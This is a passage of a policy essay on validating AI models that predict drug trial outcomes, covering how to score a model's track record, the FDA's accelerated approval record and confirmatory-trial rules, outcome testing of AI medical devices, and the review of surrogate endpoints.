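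van der Schaar, Peck and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials*, a manifesto by academics and drug company staff, propose something less ambitious. They suggest that AI simulations of whole trials could make it unnecessary to repeat a pivotal trial. If a company keeps one real trial and replaces only the other, the model needs an error rate of 2.5%, provided its mistakes are independent of the trial's. That takes 119 correct judgements, which is feasible.

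The count has a further problem, because the regulator identifies ineffective products through trials, which can be wrong. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug misses one in ten. If 63% of the drugs in phase 3 work, as in the earlier calculation, then about 15% of the drugs whose trials fail actually work. A perfect model would pass those drugs and appear to be wrong about them, so it would almost never complete a run of 119.

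A regulator can avoid this by counting a product as ineffective only if the trial's confidence interval excludes any worthwhile benefit. That leaves fewer usable trials, so the test takes longer. The regulator can instead score the size of the predicted effect, as in the comparison with a constant guess. This uses information from every trial, including those of drugs that worked.

### Pooling and new mechanisms

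The figure of 119 assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, but mistakes within a drug class probably aren't. RCT-DUPLICATE included placebo-controlled trials of three gliptins, a class of diabetes drug, and in all three cases the insurance records showed a heart benefit that the trials didn't.

| Trial | Hazard ratio in the trial | Hazard ratio in the records |
|---|---|---|
| CARMELINA | 1.02 | 0.90 |
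| TECOS | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | 1.00 | 0.81 |

All three errors came from the same flaw. Nobody in ordinary care takes a placebo, so the team compared the gliptins with older and much cheaper drugs. Patients on the cheaper drugs were probably poorer, and poorer people tend to have worse health, but insurance records capture poverty badly.

Suppose a model correctly rejects 120 ineffective drugs, ten from each of 12 classes. If it tends to be right or wrong about a whole class at once, its record is closer to 12 independent successes than to 120. Twelve successes rule out only error rates above 22%, so a regulator should ask how many classes a record covers as well as how many drugs.

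Pooling can also hide the products for which the model is worst. Suppose a model wrongly passes 1% of useless drugs in familiar classes and 20% of those with a new mechanism, and one useless drug in 20 has a new mechanism. Its overall error rate is just under 2%, within the 2.5% limit, but it passes a fifth of the useless drugs with a new mechanism, for which a trial would be most informative. Torcetrapib would have been in the new-mechanism group.

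For that reason, the third party should score drugs with new mechanisms separately. There will be few of them, so for years the record will be too short to support a strict limit. A regulator could reasonably accept predictions for another drug in a well-tested class while requiring a trial for the first drug in a new one.

The RCT-DUPLICATE team has proposed a narrower way to apply evidence from one question to another. Researchers first use patient records to reproduce a finished trial of a drug. They then apply the same method to a new use of that drug and adjust the new estimate by the error they found the first time. The correction works only if the two errors are similar, which the team calls an untestable assumption. In one test of the method, researchers used injectable semaglutide to predict the effect of the oral form. Two standard ways of balancing the patient groups gave small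 errors in opposite directions, so with one of them the correction moved the estimate the wrong way. The errors were small because the drug was the same. A regulator should expect larger ones when the disease or the comparator changes.

### Models that change during the test

AI changes so much in three years that few developers will want to leave a model unchanged for the whole test. Strictly, the record applies only to the version that made the predictions, so a retrained model has to build a new one. If regulators always applied that rule, they would only have evidence about obsolete models.

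A workable compromise is to keep the old version running when a developer releases a new one. Both then forecast the same trials before the results are known, and the third party scores the forecasts. If the forecasts agree on nearly every drug, the regulator has some reason to credit the new version with part of the old one's track record. If they often disagree, the regulator has no such reason, even if the new version does better in backtests. Trials that have already reported can't count toward the new version's record, because their results may be in its training data.

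The developer could also register the procedure for updating the model, including the data it will add and the checks each version must pass. The test then measures how well the procedure works over time. Khozin, in *AI in Drug Development*, argues for similar rules once a regulator has accepted a tool, to separate minor refinements from changes that need a fresh review. Hurricane forecasters can accept new models every year because each season brings enough storms to judge them again. Drug regulators have far fewer results, so they need to restrict changes more.

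### Who pays

A prospective test costs little compared with the trials, which drug companies are running anyway. They spend about $140 billion a year on testing in people, according to Beasley. The extra costs are the register, the staff who check the results and, for models that use patient records, access to the data.

No single company has much reason to pay for keeping a record of forecasts. A forecaster with a good record benefits, but so do its competitors if regulators see from the record that the approach works. A forecaster with a bad record would prefer not to have it kept. SABRE, the bone density project, struggled to raise money for similar reasons. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* describes a January 2026 meeting whose participants identified the same conflict between sharing data and protecting commercial assets, and recommended clarifying who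 should pay for AI infrastructure in clinical research.

The FDA is the most natural funder of the register, since it paid for much of RCT-DUPLICATE and would use the results. It could recover the money by charging developers to have their models scored. It could also require any company that asks to replace a trial with a model to show that the model has a record on the register. Developers would then have a reason to enter early, and to keep entering when a model did badly, because withdrawing would end their chance of using it in place of a trial.

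The register also has to start while companies still run the trials. Each trial a regulator waives leaves one fewer result to check a model against, so evidence about a model's errors will be easiest to collect before anyone relies on the model.

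## Approving on predictions, with follow-up and withdrawal

A model needs years to build a track record, and companies will want to use it sooner. A regulator could approve a product based on the model's prediction and require a trial afterwards to check that prediction. This protects patients only if the company finishes the trial and the regulator acts on the result. The FDA's accelerated approval route has relied on both since 1992, and its record shows how often each happens.

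### What became of drugs approved early

In 2015 two cancer doctors, Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad, examined all 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012. In 36 of them, the FDA relied on tumour shrinkage or a delay in the cancer's growth or return. Kim and Prasad then searched for later evidence on survival, with the following results after a median of 4.4 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival*.

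| Effect on survival | Accelerated approvals | Traditional approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 1 | 4 |
| No improvement | 6 | 12 |
| Unknown | 8 | 5 |

Companies had to run confirmatory trials for the 15 accelerated approvals, yet the effect on survival was still unknown for more than half of them. *Researchers Question FDA's Use of Surrogate Endpoints for Cancer Drug Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that the FDA raised a fair objection to counting only survival, which is that a drug can benefit patients in ways other than lengthening life.

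*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) therefore counted an improvement in either survival or quality of life as a benefit. It followed 46 cancer uses that won accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, which gave each company more than five years to finish a trial. Twenty had shown a benefit, 19 had not, and seven still had no results. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to full approval, so at least nine gained it without showing either benefit. Ten had been withdrawn. Longer or larger trials might still show that some of the 19 help patients, and some of the 20 benefits may be too small to matter to them, as AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) points out.

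Many conversions to full approval relied on another surrogate. Of 48 cancer uses that the FDA approved early from 2013 to 2023 and later converted, 19 had evidence of longer survival. The FDA converted 21 on progression-free survival, seven on tumour shrinkage and one despite a negative trial. Edward Cliff, the senior author, warned that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. Thirty of the 48 full approvals were for a different use, often an earlier stage of the same cancer, so the trial may never have included the patients for whom the FDA first approved the drug.

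Ian Liu and colleagues studied 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024, including 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological diseases. Craven reports that the FDA had converted 19 to full approval, 28 still had accelerated approval and three had been withdrawn. Ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogates, and in seven cases the confirmatory trial had the same endpoint as the original one. If that endpoint is a surrogate, a second trial can confirm that the drug changes it but not that patients benefit. Some of these surrogates may predict benefit as well as viral load does for HIV drugs. Liu still thinks nearly all confirmatory trials should measure clinical benefit, because the FDA can't require such a trial after conversion and companies have little reason to risk a negative result.

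Withdrawals seem to be getting faster. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of this drop may not be real, since a recently approved drug can appear in the data only if it was withdrawn quickly. Non-cancer products took 3.26 years to be converted or withdrawn, but the 28 still undecided had already waited a median of 3.70 years.

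Withdrawing an approval can still take years, as it did with lurbinectedin (Zepzelca). The FDA approved the drug in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. In the 724-patient confirmatory trial, median survival was 8.7 months on the drug alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The FDA withdrew approval for that use on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it. Patients in the trial typically lived less than a year, so waiting for deaths explains little of the delay. Severe side effects were less common on the drug (35% of patients) than on chemotherapy (64%), and lurbinectedin remains approved in combination with another drug.

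### Whether early access was worth it

Early access also extended patients' lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) uses insurance claims and trial survival results to estimate how many older Americans on Medicare took cancer drugs while they were available only through accelerated approval, and how much longer those patients lived as a result. About 179,000 people received drugs for 90 approved uses and together gained roughly 76,000 years of life. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gain.

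Of these patients, 45% took a drug that lengthened survival in trials, and 17% took one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. The estimates assume that patients in ordinary care did as well as those in trials, which may be optimistic for people over 65.

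Accelerated approval therefore produced large benefits from a few drugs and little or none from most. A regulator using a model would do best to reserve early approval for products with a large predicted effect. Delaying the others would lose little benefit, and large effects are quicker to confirm.

### What the 2022 law changed

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance, sets out the main changes:

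- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.
- By the day of approval, it must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- The company must report its progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports.
- The FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug isn't safe or effective, or the company promotes it misleadingly.

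A second draft, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), defines a trial as underway if patients have started enrolling, the target completion date is reasonable, and the company's progress makes it likely that the trial will finish on time. The FDA generally intends to refuse accelerated approval until a trial meets this definition. It allows exceptions, such as for very rare diseases or for a vaccine that researchers can test only during an outbreak. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in May 2026.

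The agency was already applying the idea. Richard Pazdur, then its head of cancer medicine, said he would not grant accelerated approval without a trial under way, even for a drug that looked safe and effective, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that most of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials at least under way.

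*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that trials finished faster when they began before approval. But companies may start sooner when they have more money or a more promising drug, so requiring an early start may speed up trials by less than this suggests. Cancer drugs typically take about three years to go from accelerated approval to a confirmed benefit, so results for drugs approved in 2023 are only now due.

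The evidence on withdrawals is also incomplete. By August 2026 the FDA had withdrawn accelerated approval for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020, and for nine other drugs, according to Li and Wei. Withdrawals began to increase before the law, so the law can't be the whole cause. The first drug withdrawn under the faster procedure was the myeloma drug Pepaxto, in 2024. According to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*, the agency's internal council on accelerated approval judged the procedure an improvement, mainly because it used fewer staff. Pazdur still called Pepaxto's withdrawal "arduous".

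Late confirmatory trials remain common. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (2026) estimates that in January 2026 overdue trials affected patient groups ranging from about 330 people with a rare sarcoma to more than 33,000 with one type of lung cancer. The wider record of studies after approval is disputed. Craven describes an analysis of 88 such trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, of which companies had completed 76 by the end of 2023, though that count doesn't show how many were on time. By contrast, Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that hundreds of required studies are behind schedule.

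One of Hilzenrath's cases is Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021, although some of its experts objected that the safety data were limited. The agency required a further safety study, but by autumn 2025 the company had enrolled only 21 of the planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably caused by the drug, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval. The 2022 rules on confirmatory trials didn't apply because Tavneos didn't have accelerated approval.

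### When nobody requires an outcome study

AI medical devices show what companies do when regulators don't ask for outcome studies at all. Most reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) followed the links from the FDA's records to registered trials and publications for every AI device the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025.

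| | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 |
| Posted results | 12 |
| Tested on patient outcomes, such as death or readmission | 3 |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy. An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found six randomised trials among the reported studies of 691 devices.

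The review counts only trials that the public can trace, so it misses companies' unpublished studies. It also doesn't compare AI devices with ordinary ones, many of which use the same route, so it doesn't show that AI devices are less well tested. And not every device needs an outcome trial. If software measures a tumour as accurately as a radiologist, that can be enough evidence that it is useful. But three in 1,357 is too few for that to be the whole explanation, and accelerated approval looks much better. Despite the delays, 39 of the 46 cancer uses had results from a confirmatory trial, which companies ran because they were required to.

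Abulibdeh and colleagues propose collecting evidence in stages: tests on existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. The order is sensible, but I wouldn't fix the sample sizes in advance. A trial of 2,000 patients has a 90% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 6%, a larger fall than most software could achieve. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% with the same probability would take about 8,600 patients. The regulator should calculate the trial's size from the benefit the company claims.

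### Terms for an approval that rests on a model

A drug approved on an AI prediction of survival would need at least the conditions that apply to accelerated approval. A regulator could attach five conditions.

*A trial that is already enrolling.* The trial must measure the outcome the model predicted, not the model's score. The simplest design is a single randomised trial. The company applies the model to everyone's early measurements, the regulator approves the drug if the prediction is good enough, and investigators keep following the same patients until they know the real outcome. The FDA already accepts this design for ordinary surrogates. Each trial would also add a prediction and a result to the model's public record.

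*A date on which approval lapses.* In 2015 Prasad called for a fixed period within which companies must show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer or better. US law now sets a completion date for the follow-up trial, but if the company misses it, the approval continues until the FDA acts. A company that suspects its drug doesn't work therefore earns more the longer the trial takes. If approval lapsed automatically, delay would cost the company money, and the company would have to make the case for continuing. In the European Union, conditional approvals last one year and companies must apply to renew them.

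A good drug could be withdrawn because its trial was slow. The regulator could extend the trial deadline once if the delay wasn't the company's fault and the data so far don't suggest harm. Patients already doing well on the drug should be able to continue taking it.

The regulator could restrict the approval to patients who have no good alternative and who resemble those in the model's data. These patients have the most to gain, and fewer people are exposed if the prediction is wrong.

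*Triggers for withdrawal.* The regulator should write these down as numbers before approval. Suppose a model predicts a hazard ratio for death of 0.75, but the drug does nothing and the trial's estimate comes out at 1. With two equal groups, the 95% margin on the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about:

*3.92 ÷ √(number of deaths)*

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, so the trial rules out the prediction once the margin is smaller than 0.288, which takes about 186 deaths. Ruling out even a 5% reduction in deaths would take about 5,800. The trigger should therefore be a failed prediction rather than proof that the drug is useless. The drug might still have a smaller benefit, so the company should get a chance to show that this justifies keeping it on the market. The regulator should also decide in advance how often to look at the data, because frequent checks make a good drug more likely to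 hit the trigger by chance.

Triggers based on side effects shouldn't depend only on company reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found at least 12,000 uncounted adverse events, after the FDA allowed some device makers to send late, inaccurate or incomplete information. The regulator should also use the side-effect data from the confirmatory trial.

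*Re-examination when the model or the patients change.* Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to agree in advance which changes to a device's model require new validation. Changes in patients can matter as much. In an independent test, a sepsis model that more than half of US hospitals had adopted missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

For a drug, the company might use the model only once, but the approval still depends on it. If the model's prediction for one drug proves wrong, the regulator should re-examine every other approval that relied on the same model, starting with drugs of the same class.

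### Will patients join the trial?

The main objection to approving first and testing later is that few patients will accept a chance of getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Patients already in the control group may leave the trial to take the drug, or take it without leaving, which makes the drug look less effective than it is. The FDA agrees that placebo-controlled trials are especially hard to run once a drug is on sale.

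The best solution is to enrol patients in the follow-up trial before approval. In its draft, the FDA tells companies to complete all or much of the enrolment first if the trial and the approval cover the same patients, and it may insist on full enrolment in difficult cases. It also wants American patients recruited early, because they will be able to get the drug once it is approved. This delays approval by the time it takes to recruit, but not by the years of follow-up, which are usually the reason for using a model.

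Patients can still leave a trial after it has fully enrolled. An insurer can help keep them enrolled by paying for the drug only within a study, as Medicare did for the class of Alzheimer's drugs that includes aducanumab. This makes joining the trial the main way to get the drug, which some people will consider unfair to patients who live far from a trial site or don't want to be randomised.

Companies can also run the trial in a different group, such as people at an earlier stage of the disease, for whom the drug isn't yet approved. This makes recruitment easier, but a good result doesn't show that the drug helps the patients who are already taking it. For some rare diseases, the FDA may accept a study without randomisation, which is reasonable if the disease follows a predictable course. But such a study would be a poor check on a model, because a comparison with past patients could contain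 the same errors as the model's training data.

Some doctors may feel it is wrong to withhold an approved drug from half the patients. But fewer than half of the early cancer approvals had shown a clinical benefit more than five years later, so patients in the control group often lose nothing. Doctors should tell patients this when inviting them to join. If a company can't run a trial even with these measures, the regulator shouldn't approve the product on a prediction. The FDA's draft takes the same position on accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

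### Retiring surrogates that fail

A failed trial usually affects only one drug's approval, and other companies can still rely on the same surrogate. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it slightly increased a muscle protein called dystrophin. The agency's scientific staff and outside advisers had recommended against approval. The FDA then approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate. When the Federation of American Scientists described the case, no company had completed a study confirming a clinical benefit.

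The Federation proposes that the FDA's advisers review the published list of surrogates every year, starting with those that have weak evidence. It also proposes that Congress let the agency remove any that show no clear link to patient outcomes. Companies have little reason to pay for research that might discredit their own endpoints, so the Federation wants public agencies such as the National Institutes of Health to fund the analyses.

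Companies may object that this would slow down new drugs. The Federation replies that reliable surrogates would make development more efficient, and that companies could still use unproven ones for accelerated approval. This reply is less convincing for small companies, which may have planned their only trial around an endpoint that the FDA then retires. The agency could address this by letting trials already under way finish under the old rules, while requiring a confirmatory trial that measures the clinical outcome.

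Advisers don't have time to fully review each of the more than 200 surrogates on the list every year. The FDA could instead review a surrogate whenever results come in from a confirmatory trial of a drug approved on it, and at least every five years. If the evidence for a surrogate is weak, the FDA could stop accepting it for traditional approval but still allow it for accelerated approval. If several drugs improved the surrogate without helping patients, the FDA should remove it from the list.

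An AI-computed endpoint should face the same review. When the FDA retires an endpoint, it should also re-examine the drugs it approved on that endpoint, starting with those that have the worst side effects and no trial in progress.
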